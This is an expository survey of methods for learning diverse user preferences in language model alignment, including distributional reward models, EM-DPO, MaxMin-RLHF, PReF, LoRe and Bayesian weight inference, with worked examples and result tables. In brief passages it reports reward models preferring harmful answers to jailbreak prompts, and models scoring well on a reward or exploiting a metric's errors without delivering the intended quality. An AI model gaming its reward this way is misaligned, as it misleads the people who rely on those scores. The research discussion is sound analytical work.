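The pooled data do not show this. Across all users, A wins 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50% of comparisons. This matches the model's prediction, so a developer who checks its calibration will find nothing wrong. The average training loss on these comparisons is 0.69. A model given which half each user belongs to could reach 0.33, but the developer has no reason to think a lower loss is possible.

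Exact ties are rare, but near-ties cause the same problem. Because the weights are non-negative and sum to one, the gap between two weighted sums lies between the smallest and largest gaps on the individual objectives. If A leads by 0.3 on helpfulness, trails by 0.2 on harmlessness and ties on honesty, A's predicted share stays between 45% and 57% whatever the weights, far from 90% or 10%.

The developer can detect the misfit if they know which labels came from the same person, even if they know nothing else about the users. Suppose each user judges ten pairs of this kind. If everyone chose at random, only about 2% of users would favour one style over the other in at least nine of the ten pairs. With the two groups above, about 74% would.

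### Unknown groups and unnamed influences

A preference can be "unobserved" in the sense that the developer doesn't know which group a user belongs to. In the wasp-nest example, parents of small children might want the careful method (answer B) and pest controllers the full one (answer D). A company that never asked about children or occupations can still serve both groups if users can state their own weights. A parent who sets the weight on helpfulness to 0.5 gets B, and a pest controller who sets it to 0.8 gets D.

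It can also mean that none of the named objectives covers the influence, as in the example of the manager. Even if every user there declared which half they belonged to, the weighted sum wouldn't work, because the developer would have no weights to give them. Someone would first have to notice that directness matters, add it to the list of objectives, and collect ratings for it.

The weights may be unable to adjust for an influence on preferences even when it is easy to name, such as family income. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a company that trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. Most customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less.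 This is slightly better for the majority, but low-income students may miss information they need to pay for college.

Even if the company asks about income, a low-income student can't get the financial aid information back by changing the weights when the only objectives are helpfulness and harmlessness and the helpfulness ratings come from the same customers. Adding an objective such as "covers financial aid" would fix this. Stated weights work when the objectives distinguish between answers in the way the user cares about, whether or not the user's group has a name.

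Siththaranjan and colleagues define hidden context to include differences between annotators, the instructions they were following, the day of the week, and lapses of judgement. Some of these are influences no developer would want a model to cater to. A company might well want separate answers for workplaces with direct and indirect communication styles, but not a separate assistant for people who were tired when they labelled the data. Finding a pattern in the labels isn't enough to determine whether it reflects a difference the developer would want to cater to.

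### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues don't try to sort annotators into groups. They change the reward model so that it predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. In one version, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and treats the scores as normally distributed. The probability that A beats B is then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

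where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the other version, the developer fixes a set of evenly spaced scores and the model predicts a probability for each. A beats B as often as a score drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B, with ties counting half. In both versions, training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The spread is meant to represent disagreement caused by hidden context, not a shortage of data, so it may not shrink to zero even with unlimited labels.

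Siththaranjan and colleagues measure hidden context across a whole dataset with a version of r², the standard measure of how much a regression explains. They divide the variance of the answers' mean scores by the sum of that variance and the average variance of the scores for each answer. A value of 1 means that the answers alone account for the scores. If the means have a variance of 4 and the average variance of the scores for each answer is 1, r² is 4 / 5 = 0.8.

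The researchers tested this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The dataset records which instruction the workers followed, so the researchers could hide this information from the model and see whether r² fell.

| Training data | r², mean and deviation | r², fixed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, pooled | 0.53 | 0.41 |

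It fell in both versions, so the method can detect that a dataset mixes two objectives without labels for either. The levels are hard to interpret, though, because 0.53 came from pooled data in one version and from harmlessness data alone in the other. A developer with a single dataset and no cleaner subset for comparison wouldn't know whether 0.53 was good or bad.

Siththaranjan and colleagues then used the predicted range to deal with jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a model into giving harmful answers. Each jailbreak prompt was paired with one safe and one harmful answer, and they counted how often a reward model scored the harmful one higher. They also measured how often it picked the more helpful answer to harmless prompts. The cautious versions in the table score each answer by the 1st percentile of its range instead of its mean.

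| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, pooled data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation, pooled | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed scores, pooled | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed scores, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

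The pooled data disagree about harmful but useful answers, so the model gives these answers a wide range of scores. Suppose a harmful answer has a mean score of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and a refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful answer scores higher in 74% of comparisons, but its 1st percentile is −1.5, compared with −0.2 for the refusal, so a cautious developer would choose the refusal.

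Predicting a range helps only if the developer uses it cautiously. When scored by their means, both new models preferred the harmful answer more often than the ordinary pooled model did. These figures describe reward models choosing between ready-made answers, and a chatbot trained with those reward models might behave differently. Siththaranjan and colleagues say that training separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness could solve the problem if the developer knew which objective each label reflected. Their method is for cases where nobody recorded the objective, for example because annotators read the same instructions differently.

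Distributional preference learning can't give each half of the workforce its preferred answer. At best, the model learns that both answers have a wide range of scores, and a cautious choice would then be a third answer that neither half strongly dislikes. The model has to learn the width of those ranges from comparisons with other answers, because the two means here are equal and the formula gives 50% whatever the standard deviations are.

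### EM-DPO: finding types and training a policy for each

Chidambaram and colleagues do try to find the groups. They assume that every annotator belongs to one of K types, each with its own reward function, and that the dataset shows which labels came from the same annotator. Their algorithm, EM-DPO, combines DPO with expectation-maximisation, a standard method for fitting models with a missing variable, which here is each annotator's type.

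The algorithm keeps one policy π_k for each type and an estimate η_k of the type's share of the population. It alternates between two steps. The first estimates the probability γ_ik that annotator i belongs to type k:

γ_ik = η_k L_ik / (η₁ L_i1 + … + η_K L_iK)

L_ik is the probability that a person of type k would have given all of annotator i's labels. To get it, multiply together the probabilities P_k of the individual choices, which DPO computes from π_k and the reference model. (The algorithm as printed leaves out DPO's β, but the derivation in the appendix includes it.)

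The second step updates the shares and the policies. The new η_k is the average of γ_ik over all annotators. The new π_k is the policy that maximises

Σ_i γ_ik Σ_j log P_k(choice j of annotator i)

This is ordinary DPO, except that each annotator's comparisons count in proportion to the probability that the annotator belongs to type k.

In the workplace example, suppose the algorithm already has two equally common types, direct and indirect, whose policies predict direct advice 90% and 10% of the time. If an annotator chooses direct advice twice and indirect advice once, L is 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.081 for the direct type and 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.009 for the indirect type. The probability that the annotator is the direct type is 0.081 / 0.090, or 90%, so 90% of the weight of these comparisons goes to training the direct policy and 10% to training the other. If all three choices were direct, the probability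 would be 99.9%.

The algorithm needs an initial guess about which annotators belong together. If every policy begins as a copy of the reference model and every type has an equal share, each policy gives every choice a probability of 50%, so every γ_ik is 1/K. All the policies then train on the same weighted data, and nothing makes them diverge. Chidambaram and colleagues took their initial guess from K-means, a common clustering algorithm, and warn that the result is sensitive to this choice. Expectation-maximisation can also settle on a solution that isn't the best one.

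The developer must also choose K. Chidambaram and colleagues chose four by testing on extra preference data from each of their simulated groups. A real developer would need detailed preferences from a small but diverse set of people, without knowing in advance what kind of diversity to look for. Memory use grows in proportion to K, and compute grows at least as fast.

The derivation also assumes that an annotator's type is independent of the prompts. This is reasonable when the developer assigns prompts at random, but it probably fails for data like Anthropic's, where the annotators wrote their own side of the conversation.

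### The test on four countries

The main test used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of national survey results on politics, religion, economics and similar topics. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated 1,500 training users, of whom 15% were British, 20% Indonesian, 30% Mexican and 35% Pakistani. Each user answered 32 questions, for a total of 48,000 comparisons. A simulated user picked an answer with the probabilities found in that country's survey, and the program chose one of the other options at random as the rejected answer. For example, a Mexican user had an 84% chance of supporting the use of the army against drug traffickers and a 13% chance of opposing it.

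The model was Mistral 7B, and the algorithm ran for five rounds without information about the users' countries. GPT-4 wrote ten rewordings of every question. Training used eight of the eleven versions and left three for validation and testing, so the test used new wordings of questions from training.

The table shows how often each method ranked a test comparison correctly. The K-means baseline clustered users by the text of their preferred answers and then ran DPO on each cluster. The last row comes from policies trained on the users' true countries.

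| Method | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| K-means, then DPO | 70.2% | 71.8% | 74.7% | 76.5% |
| EM-DPO | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% |
| DPO with true countries | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% |

EM-DPO gained 2.9 points over plain DPO for Britain, the smallest group, and 1.3 for Pakistan, the largest. It lost 1.7 points for Indonesia and 0.7 for Mexico. Weighted by each country's share of users, the overall gain is about 0.3 points. Chidambaram and colleagues don't give error bars, and differences this small could easily be noise.

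Even when users were grouped by their true country, four policies raised the weighted accuracy by only about 0.9 points over a single policy, and they lowered accuracy for Mexico. Wrongly grouped users therefore can't be the whole reason for EM-DPO's losses. Perhaps the dataset left little to gain because the four countries agree on most of the questions.

EM-DPO looks better on the reward margin, which is the average gap between the implied rewards of the preferred and the rejected answer. Its margins ran from 0.85 for Britain to 1.62 for Pakistan, against 0.61 to 1.19 for plain DPO. In all four cases, its margins were also larger than those of the policies trained on true countries. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that EM-DPO found structure inside the countries. But a policy can also increase its margins by moving further from the reference model, without ranking any more pairs correctly,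 and the accuracies fit this explanation at least as well as theirs.

The scoring helps methods that train several policies, because Chidambaram and colleagues scored each country using the policy with the highest average margin on that country's own test data. In ordinary use, nobody would make that selection for the user. There were four policies to choose from for EM-DPO, two for the K-means baseline, and one for plain DPO.

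The simulated users also fit the algorithm's assumptions unusually well. When a Mexican user compares supporting the army's role with opposing it, the odds of "support" winning are 84 to 13, which is a Bradley-Terry model with a reward gap of 1.9. Everyone from the same country has the same probabilities, and once the country is known, a user's answer to one question doesn't help predict the next. The data therefore contain exactly four types of user. Real Mexicans disagree with one another in consistent ways, and some probably have more in common with people in Britain than with their neighbours.

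Chidambaram and colleagues accept that real preferences probably lie on a continuum, but they defend discrete types as easier to interpret and as a standard approximation in psychometrics and economics. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) describes a method that needs no group assignments. It starts with a random collection of candidate reward functions or policies, then goes through the recorded preferences in random order, keeping only the remaining candidates that do best on each one. Repeating this with different orders produces a varied set of candidates. Each is Pareto-optimal within the initial collection, though a better one may exist outside it.

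### One policy for users of unknown type

New users arrive with no labels, so a company that has trained four policies doesn't know which to give them. One natural goal is a single policy with the highest average reward across users, but *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that anonymous preferences can't reveal that average. Chidambaram and colleagues instead minimise the largest regret of any type. The regret of type k under a policy π is

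R_k(π) = average reward of type k under π_k − average reward of type k under π

where π_k is the policy trained for that type. It measures what the type loses by not having its own model. As in DPO, the trained policies imply the rewards, so this step needs no separate reward models.

Suppose there are two types. Type 1 loses 4 points if it gets type 2's policy, and type 2 loses 2 points if it gets type 1's. A system that uses type 1's policy two-thirds of the time gives type 1 an expected regret of 4 × 1/3 = 1.33, and type 2 an expected regret of 2 × 2/3 = 1.33. Any other mixture raises the regret of one of them. One version of the method, min-max regret aggregation, searches for this kind of mixture. The version in the experiments trains a new policy:

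1. Give all the types equal weight.
2. Weight each annotator's comparisons by the weights of the types the annotator probably belongs to, and train with DPO for a few batches.
3. Estimate each type's regret under the current policy.
4. Shift weight toward the types with the most regret, and repeat from step 2.

The full objective also penalizes moving away from the reference model and counts negative regrets as zero. Chidambaram and colleagues compared the result with plain DPO and with an equal mixture of the EM-DPO policies, using data from the four countries and a second dataset of simulated personalities.

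| Method | Largest regret, countries | Largest regret, personalities |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max regret aggregation | 1.73 | 3.44 |
| Plain DPO | 3.18 | 4.14 |
| Equal mixture of policies | 3.54 | 6.26 |

Mexico had the largest regret under all three methods. The aggregated policy cut it by 46% compared with plain DPO, and the other three countries had no regret. Chidambaram and colleagues describe the regrets on the personality data as almost halved, which is true compared with the equal mixture. Compared with plain DPO, the reduction was only 17%, and one of the four groups did slightly worse (1.74 against 1.46).

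It isn't clear how much of the improvement over plain DPO comes from changing the weights. When all the types have equal weight, every annotator also has equal weight, because each annotator's type probabilities add up to one, so the first round is plain DPO. At the paper's learning rate of 0.01, a difference of 3.5 in regret changes the relative weight of two types by only about 4% per round. The twenty rounds also process about 160,000 comparisons, counting repeats, so longer training could explain some of the gain.

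Regret compares the aggregated policy with the policy that EM-DPO trained for a group, so zero regret doesn't mean that the group got the best possible answers. If EM-DPO grouped people badly or trained a weak policy, the aggregated policy could match it without serving them well.

### MaxMin-RLHF and the choice of fairness rule

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed learning several reward models and protecting the worst-off group. Its algorithm assigns each annotator entirely to the reward model that best explains their labels, whereas EM-DPO splits an annotator between types when their type is uncertain. The MaxMin-RLHF algorithm then uses reinforcement learning to raise the reward of whichever group currently has the lowest.

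Maximising the lowest reward and minimising the largest regret can select different policies. Suppose one policy gives groups 1 and 2 average rewards of 10 and 3, and another gives them 6 and 4. Maximising the lowest reward selects the second policy, although group 1 loses four points and group 2 gains only one. Minimising the largest regret selects the first. The lowest-reward rule also depends on the zero of each group's scale, which comparisons don't determine. Adding 10 to all of group 2's rewards would make that rule select the first policy. It wouldn't change any regrets, because regret is a difference between two rewards for the same group and the added constant cancels.

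Regret still depends on the size of the reward gaps. In the Bradley-Terry model, people who choose more consistently have larger gaps, so a group of decisive people can have more regret than a group of hesitant people who care just as much.

*MaxMin-RLHF* gives clearer evidence than GlobalOpinionQA that pooling can hurt a minority. Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups with conflicting preferences, and trained a single reward model on different mixtures of the two. When the groups were equal in size, the model correctly predicted 66.8% of one group's choices and 70.4% of the other's. When the first group outnumbered the second ten to one, accuracy rose to 71.6% for the first but fell to 42% for the second, which is worse than guessing.

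The reported total accuracy fell from 68.6% to 56.8%, but that total gives both groups equal weight. If the groups were weighted ten to one, as in the training data, it would be 68.9%. A developer who tested the model on a random sample of the same users would therefore have seen no decline.

With 60 simulated training users from two equal groups, the clustering step assigned every user to the correct group after four rounds. The final policy beat the original model in 57.5% of comparisons for one group and 60% for the other. Ordinary RLHF on the ten-to-one data won 55.1% and 45.1%. GPT-4 both simulated the annotators and judged the answers, so these results show that the method can recover preferences as GPT-4 portrays them. The groups were also easier to separate than real people are likely to be.

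### Learning objectives without naming them

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, also cluster users and assign each one to a single group. Their analysis makes the cost of more groups explicit. With few groups, each model fits its members badly; with many, each model has too little data. They also propose a way to avoid groups altogether by giving each user i a personal reward

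r_i(x, y) = θ_i · ψ(x, y)

where ψ is a list of k features that the system learns from everyone's comparisons, and θ_i is a list of k numbers for that user. This is a weighted sum, like the ones in multi-objective alignment, but the data determine the objectives and the weights can be negative. In the workplace example, one feature could come to represent directness without anyone having thought of it, and the two halves of the workforce would have opposite weights on it.

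Sharing the features saves a lot of data because there are fewer parameters to learn. Suppose a language model represents each answer with 4,000 numbers and there are 1,000 users. Separate linear reward models would need four million parameters. If ten shared features are enough, the system needs 40,000 parameters to compute them and 10,000 for the users' weights. A new user adds only ten more. Park and colleagues prove guarantees for this method, assuming that the shared features can express everyone's rewards and that the users' weights are diverse enough to reveal all the features.

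If the company needs a single model, it still has to combine the personal rewards. Park and colleagues use a family of rules with an adjustable number α:

(1/α) × log( average of exp(α r_i) )

As α approaches zero, this rule gives the average reward, and as α goes to minus infinity, it gives the lowest reward, which MaxMin-RLHF maximizes. For two users with rewards of 0 and 4, the average is 2, and the rule with α = −1 gives 0.68.

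Protecting the worst-off user gives people a reason to exaggerate. Park and colleagues describe annotators who report how strongly they favour each of two answers. One prefers the first answer by 60 to 40, and everyone else prefers the second by 80 to 20. A rule that takes the lowest support for each answer and rescales the two figures to sum to one gives the first answer a one-third share. If the lone annotator claims a preference of about 87 to 13, the result becomes 60 to 40, which is that annotator's true preference. Park and colleagues design charges, which ordinary preference collection lacks, to make honest reporting the best strategy. They suggest that a government could impose the charges as taxes or a company could build them into its payments.

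Learned features are also hard for people to inspect. Even in theory, comparisons determine the features only up to a rotation, which means that mixing the features together and mixing the weights in the same way leaves the predicted choices unchanged. A single feature therefore needn't correspond to anything a person could name. The system could learn that two users differ in how direct they want responses to be, but neither user could find a directness setting to change, and an auditor couldn't identify one from the weights.

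## The case for inferring the weights from people's choices

Someone who can't put a number on how much directness matters to them can still pick which of two replies they would rather send to their manager. In some methods, the developer therefore keeps the weighted sum but shows a person pairs of answers and infers the weights that best explain their choices. Bayesian Pairwise Merging (BPM), which Shen and colleagues published in September 2026, starts with named objectives and infers only the weights. Two methods from 2025, PReF and LoRe, also learn the objectives from many people's comparisons.

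Inferring the weights helps even people who are good with numbers. In the wasp-nest example, grading harmlessness out of twenty instead of ten changed the answer given to a user who had set a helpfulness weight of 0.7. If the developer had fitted the weight to that user's choices instead, the fit would have compensated for the new scale. With enough choices, the weight would have been 0.82, and the user would still have received answer D.

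### Working out a weight from one choice

Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness are the only objectives, and the developer considers three weights on helpfulness, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, all equally likely at first. The user picks an answer that is 2 points better on helpfulness and 2 points worse on harmlessness than the alternative. If the weight on helpfulness is w, the chosen answer's weighted sum minus the alternative's is 2w − 2(1 − w), or 4w − 2. The Bradley-Terry model converts this difference into the probability that the user picks that answer.

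| Weight on helpfulness | Reward gap | Probability of the choice | Belief after one choice | Belief after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.2 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.66 |

Dividing each of the three probabilities by their sum, 1.5, gives the posterior, which is the distribution over weights after one choice. Its mean is 0.61, up from 0.5. A second choice of the same kind would raise the mean to 0.68, and a second choice in the opposite direction would return it to 0.5.

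The estimate moves slowly because the model allows for inconsistent choices. Even a user whose true weight is 0.2 would make the first choice 23% of the time. If the user were more decisive, with every reward gap twice as large, a single choice would have raised the mean to 0.67. The developer therefore has to estimate both how consistent the user is and what the user wants.

A person's choice between two answers helps us infer the weights only if it forces a trade-off between the objectives. If one answer is 2 points better on both objectives, the weighted sum favours it by 2 whatever the weights are, so all three candidates give that choice the same probability, 88%.

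### Bayesian Pairwise Merging

BPM does this calculation with 16 to 29 objectives and a continuous range of weights:

1. Score both answers on every objective, and standardise the scores so that large units don't dominate.
2. Subtract one answer's scores from the other's, and divide by the largest difference. This gives a list d of numbers between −1 and 1.
3. Model the choice as P(A preferred to B) = σ(w·d / τ), where the temperature τ is low for consistent people and high for erratic ones.
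4. Start from a prior that expects equal weights on average, update it on the person's choices, and take the mean of the posterior.
5. Use that mean as the coefficients for averaging the parameters of ready-made expert models, one per objective, as in Rewarded Soups.

The temperature is necessary because w·d can't exceed 1, so if τ were fixed at 1, no predicted probability could go above 73% or below 27%. The division in step 2 also discards the size of the differences, so an answer that gains 2 points on one objective and loses 2 on another counts the same as one that gains and loses 0.02. Before a person has made any choices, the method returns an equal merge of all the experts.

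Shen and colleagues tested BPM on summaries of radiology reports, image captions and short stories. Language models played the users, following written descriptions of people such as an emergency doctor or a children's librarian who wants clear language and a reassuring ending. BPM had access to the users' choices but not to their descriptions. Each simulated user compared every pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded ties and any choice that changed with the order. The remaining choices were therefore more consistent than a real person's would be. The same language model, with the same description, then judged the finished models on new inputs.

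The table shows how often simulated users preferred BPM's output to each alternative, leaving out ties, after 100 comparisons per user. Maximum-likelihood weights come from the same choice model without the prior. The last row uses an estimator that Shen and colleagues adapted from *Spectral Souping* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026), which allows negative weights.

| BPM against | Summaries | Captions | Stories |
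|---|---|---|---|
| Equal merge of all experts | 91.7% | 77.1% | 64.3% |
| Weights a language model wrote from the user's description | 59.6% | 72.0% | 58.9% |
| Written principles inferred from the choices, put in the prompt | 74.4% | 48.2% | 44.0% |
| DPO on the same choices | 37.9% | 7.9% | 36.1% |
| Maximum-likelihood weights | 28.4% | 44.7% | 43.4% |
| Adapted Spectral Souping weights | 24.3% | 15.6% | 33.2% |

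People's choices clearly contain useful information. BPM beat the equal merge on all three tasks with as few as ten comparisons, and it beat weights that a language model wrote from the user's description. But other methods did better with the same choices. DPO beat BPM on all three tasks, though it needs a training run for every user. Maximum-likelihood weights, which take no more compute than BPM's, also beat BPM and were still slightly ahead after 500 comparisons.

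The prior makes the estimated weights more stable. Shen and colleagues fitted weights to three different samples of 25 comparisons from the same simulated user and added up the absolute differences between the resulting weights, a total that can't exceed 2. On summaries, the average was 1.00 for maximum likelihood and 0.11 for BPM. However, an estimate that barely moves from its starting point will also be stable, and the uncertainty results suggest that this explains much of the difference.

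In simulations where the true weights were drawn from BPM's prior, its 90% intervals contained the true coefficients (the weights divided by the temperature) 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. Intervals based on the prior alone, which ignore the choices, contained them 89.8% and 89.9% of the time and were slightly narrower. Across a broader set of simulations with up to 100 comparisons, the intervals for the weights were still 92 to 100% as wide as before any feedback. BPM's intervals accurately reflect this large remaining uncertainty as long as the prior is right, but coverage fell to between 71% and 77% when the researchers fitted a prior twice as concentrated as the one that generated the weights.

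Part of the reason is that 29 weights that sum to one can vary in 28 independent directions, and each comparison gives direct information about at most one of them. Ten comparisons therefore give no direct information about at least 18 directions. The merged models presumably improve anyway because many of the objectives overlap, so a roughly correct change in the weights is enough.

### From inferred weights to a model

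Good estimates of someone's weights aren't necessarily good coefficients for merging experts. Shen and colleagues assume separately that they are, and tested this on captions. They selected whichever of the individual experts, the equal merge and twenty random merges had the highest weighted-sum reward under the inferred weights. The selection was always a single expert, and its reward was higher than that of BPM's merge in 125 of 126 cases.

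On summaries, the researchers asked the simulated users instead. After 100 comparisons, BPM's win rate against the equal merge was 53.5 percentage points higher than that of the candidate selected by weighted-sum reward. The two tests cover different tasks, so they don't prove that a higher weighted sum made any particular model worse. But they are consistent with the yogurt refusals, where a model scored well on a reward without giving people the quality the reward was named for. An expert trained on a single metric could have learned to exploit that metric's errors, and averaging it with 28 others may weaken that effect.

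The inferred weights also work without merging. For two of the simulated doctors, Shen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a new model on the weighted-sum reward. One doctor preferred their own model to one trained with equal weights in 98% of decided comparisons, and the other did in 85%. Each also preferred their own model to the other doctor's almost every time.

Swapping models between users tests whether a method has learned something personal, because both users would prefer a model that was simply better overall. In all six pairs of simulated users that Shen and colleagues tested, each user preferred their own model. The only human test had one participant, a member of the research team, who chose captions under two written descriptions, "Picture Book" and "Magazine Editor". Under each description, the participant preferred the matching model in about 95% of the comparisons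 that weren't ties (89 of 94 and 93 of 96). The models' labels were hidden, but the participant knew the hypothesis and was following instructions rather than expressing a personal taste.

### Learning the objectives from other people's choices

BPM needs a scorer for every objective. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), which introduced PReF, and *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) remove this requirement. Both use the same form of personal reward as Park and colleagues, r_i(x, y) = λ_i · φ(x, y), where φ contains the learned components that all users share and λ_i contains user i's weights. The two newer papers show how to fit a new user's weights from a handful of answers and test whether the result suits that person.

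PReF starts from a table with a row for every user and a column for every pair of answers. Each filled cell records which answer the user chose. If people differ in only a few ways, a few patterns across the columns, weighted differently for each user, will reproduce most of the rows. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, finds a first version of these patterns, or components. A neural network then learns to compute them from the text, so they also apply to answers nobody has judged. LoRe starts from an existing reward model that represents each answer as 4,096 numbers, and learns its components as linear combinations of those numbers. It also requires each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to one, while PReF allows negative weights.

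For a new user, the components stay fixed and only the weights are unknown, so fitting them is an ordinary logistic regression. To choose the next question, PReF finds the direction in which the user's weights are still most uncertain and has a language model write two responses that differ mainly in that direction. Fifteen questions chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

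The table gives the main results for new users. A "win" means the judge preferred the personalised answer to an ordinary one. LoRe's figures show how often it predicted which of two existing answers the person had chosen, compared with a single reward model trained on everybody's choices.

| Test | New users | Choices per new user | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF, seven style attributes | Simulated | 10 | 83% wins |
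| PReF, PRISM conversations | Simulated | 10 | 80% wins |
| PReF, volunteers | 28 real people | 15 | 67% wins |
| LoRe, mixtures of ten reward models | 1,000 simulated | 9 | 93.3% predicted, against 86.4% |
| LoRe, Reddit summaries | 20 real annotators | 50 | 66.2% predicted, against 60.0% |
| LoRe, PRISM conversations | 643 real people | about 4 | 71.0% predicted, against 61.0% |

The results are best with simulated users, partly because of how those users were designed. In LoRe, each simulated user's tastes were an exact weighted sum of ten reward models, which is the structure the method assumes. In PReF, each simulated user had two traits drawn from seven attributes, such as a preference for short or long answers.

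The volunteer study is the best evidence that a few choices can change what a real person receives. Each volunteer compared 30 pairs of answers without knowing that the first 15 were for learning and the last 15 for testing. In the test, personalised answers beat the default answers of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main chat model at the time, with a 95% confidence interval for the win rate of 57% to 77%. PReF had learned its components entirely from simulated users, so they carried over to real people to some extent. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from personalisation. If most volunteers liked shorter answers than GPT-4o gives by default, making everyone's answers shorter would also have won. Giving volunteers answers fitted to somebody else, as Shen and colleagues did with their simulated users, would have shown this.

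LoRe's tests on real people involve no new answers because, as Bose and colleagues explain, the people in an old dataset aren't available to judge them, and language models standing in for those people tend to favour majority tastes. The gain on PRISM, a collection of conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and 21 language models, is surprisingly large for four choices per person. On Reddit summaries, with 50 choices per person, the gain was 6 points, but it shrank to 2 when the researchers trained both models on more data from the original annotators.

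*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises both methods for fitting each user's weights in isolation and for treating the result as a single exact value. PReF does track its uncertainty while choosing questions, but passes on only the best estimate. This matters with four or even fifteen noisy choices, because many quite different weight vectors would explain them about equally well.

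### Choices that belong to one person

All of these methods require data that shows which choices came from the same person. In the worked example, the second choice raised the estimate to 0.68 only because the developer knew that the same user had made both. EM-DPO, which sorts annotators into unnamed types, has the same requirement. A dataset that records only prompts, answers and winners doesn't meet it.

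PReF also requires several people to judge the same pair of answers, and Shenfeld and colleagues note that most public datasets lack this overlap. PRISM is one of them, so they had language models simulate 50 preferences for each prompt, which is why their PRISM users count as simulated. Bose and colleagues used the original PRISM choices and relied on the existing reward model's representation to connect one person's conversations with another's.

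Learning the components also requires people who weight them differently. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) explains why, in work on simulated robots where a separate reward model learns from each of several known teachers. Each label constrains only one weighted combination of the components. Suppose a teacher cares equally about speed and energy use, and three runs score (4, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 4). All three have a weighted sum of 2, so the teacher chooses among them at random, and no number of these labels will reveal that the runs differ. A teacher with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would give them sums of 2.4, 2.0 and 1.6, so that teacher's choices could reveal the difference.

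LEMUR gets around this by drawing slightly different weights for each question and having the teacher judge using those weights. A human teacher would then have to apply numerical weights, which inference was supposed to spare people from doing. PReF and LoRe get the variation from differences between users instead. Neither approach removes every decision about weights. LEMUR, for example, never infers how much each teacher should count and produces a set of policies to choose from.

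A single set of weights may not describe a user, even when their choices are enough to estimate one well. All three language-model methods use one set of weights per person for every prompt. But a nurse might want full detail about drug doses and a cautious answer about tax. In the worked example, one choice of each kind would leave the helpfulness weight at 0.5, which suits neither question.

### Components without names

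Like the features of Park and colleagues, a learned component may not match anything a person could name. For example, a system might learn the sum and the difference of formality and length, and a user who cares only about formality would then have weights of (0.5, 0.5). LoRe's restrictions on the weights rule out some of these mixtures, but the remaining components still don't come with names.

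Shenfeld and colleagues tried to name the components afterwards by showing GPT-4 the answers that scored highest and lowest on each one and asking for a label. The labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which are close to the attributes used to generate the simulated users. The researchers knew those attributes in advance, so they could check the labels against them. There is no such list for real people, so a plausible but wrong label could go unnoticed.

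Chow and colleagues prefer to start with named attributes and train an expert for each. Their method mixes the experts' outputs and learns the mixing weights from a user's choices. They argue that such a set of experts is easier to interpret, and that a developer can add or remove attributes later. But in their experiments on UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores answers for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, they trained 30 experts on random mixtures of the four qualities, so the weight on one of those experts is hardly easier to interpret than the weight on a learned component.

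### Users outside the span

A weighted sum can represent only preferences that some combination of its components produces (their span). If people in the training data didn't differ in how direct they wanted workplace advice to be, nothing would lead PReF or LoRe to learn a component for it, and no choice of weights for a new user can add one. Named objectives have the same limit. One of Shen and colleagues' simulated readers prefers stories in which wrongdoers make amends to equally well-written stories in which they are punished, and scores for imagery, coherence and dialogue can't distinguish two such stories.

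Requiring non-negative weights narrows the span further. If one component rewards formal answers, PReF can serve someone who dislikes formality by giving that component a negative weight, while LoRe needs another component that rewards informality. This restriction might be one reason why the adapted Spectral Souping weights beat BPM's so often, though Shen and colleagues didn't isolate its effect.

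Chow and colleagues measured what happens as the span shrinks. They tested their method on UltraFeedback, on writing prompts for an image generator and on coaching people about sleep, each with five simulated users whom the experts hadn't been trained on. With the full set of experts, the mixtures reached 83%, 88% and 72% of the performance of a model trained for each user separately. The researchers then removed experts at random, one at a time. Performance dropped sharply below seven experts for UltraFeedback, five for image prompts and 13 for sleep coaching, which had only 15 experts to begin with. UltraFeedback scores only four qualities, so counting the named qualities would have underestimated how many experts the method needed.

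A developer may not notice that a user falls outside the span. In the workplace example, both answers have the same scores on every named objective, so the choice doesn't change BPM's estimate of the weights. If the scores differ slightly for unrelated reasons, someone who always picks the direct answer looks erratic, and the fitted temperature rises. The posterior only describes uncertainty about the weights on the listed objectives, so it doesn't show that one is missing.

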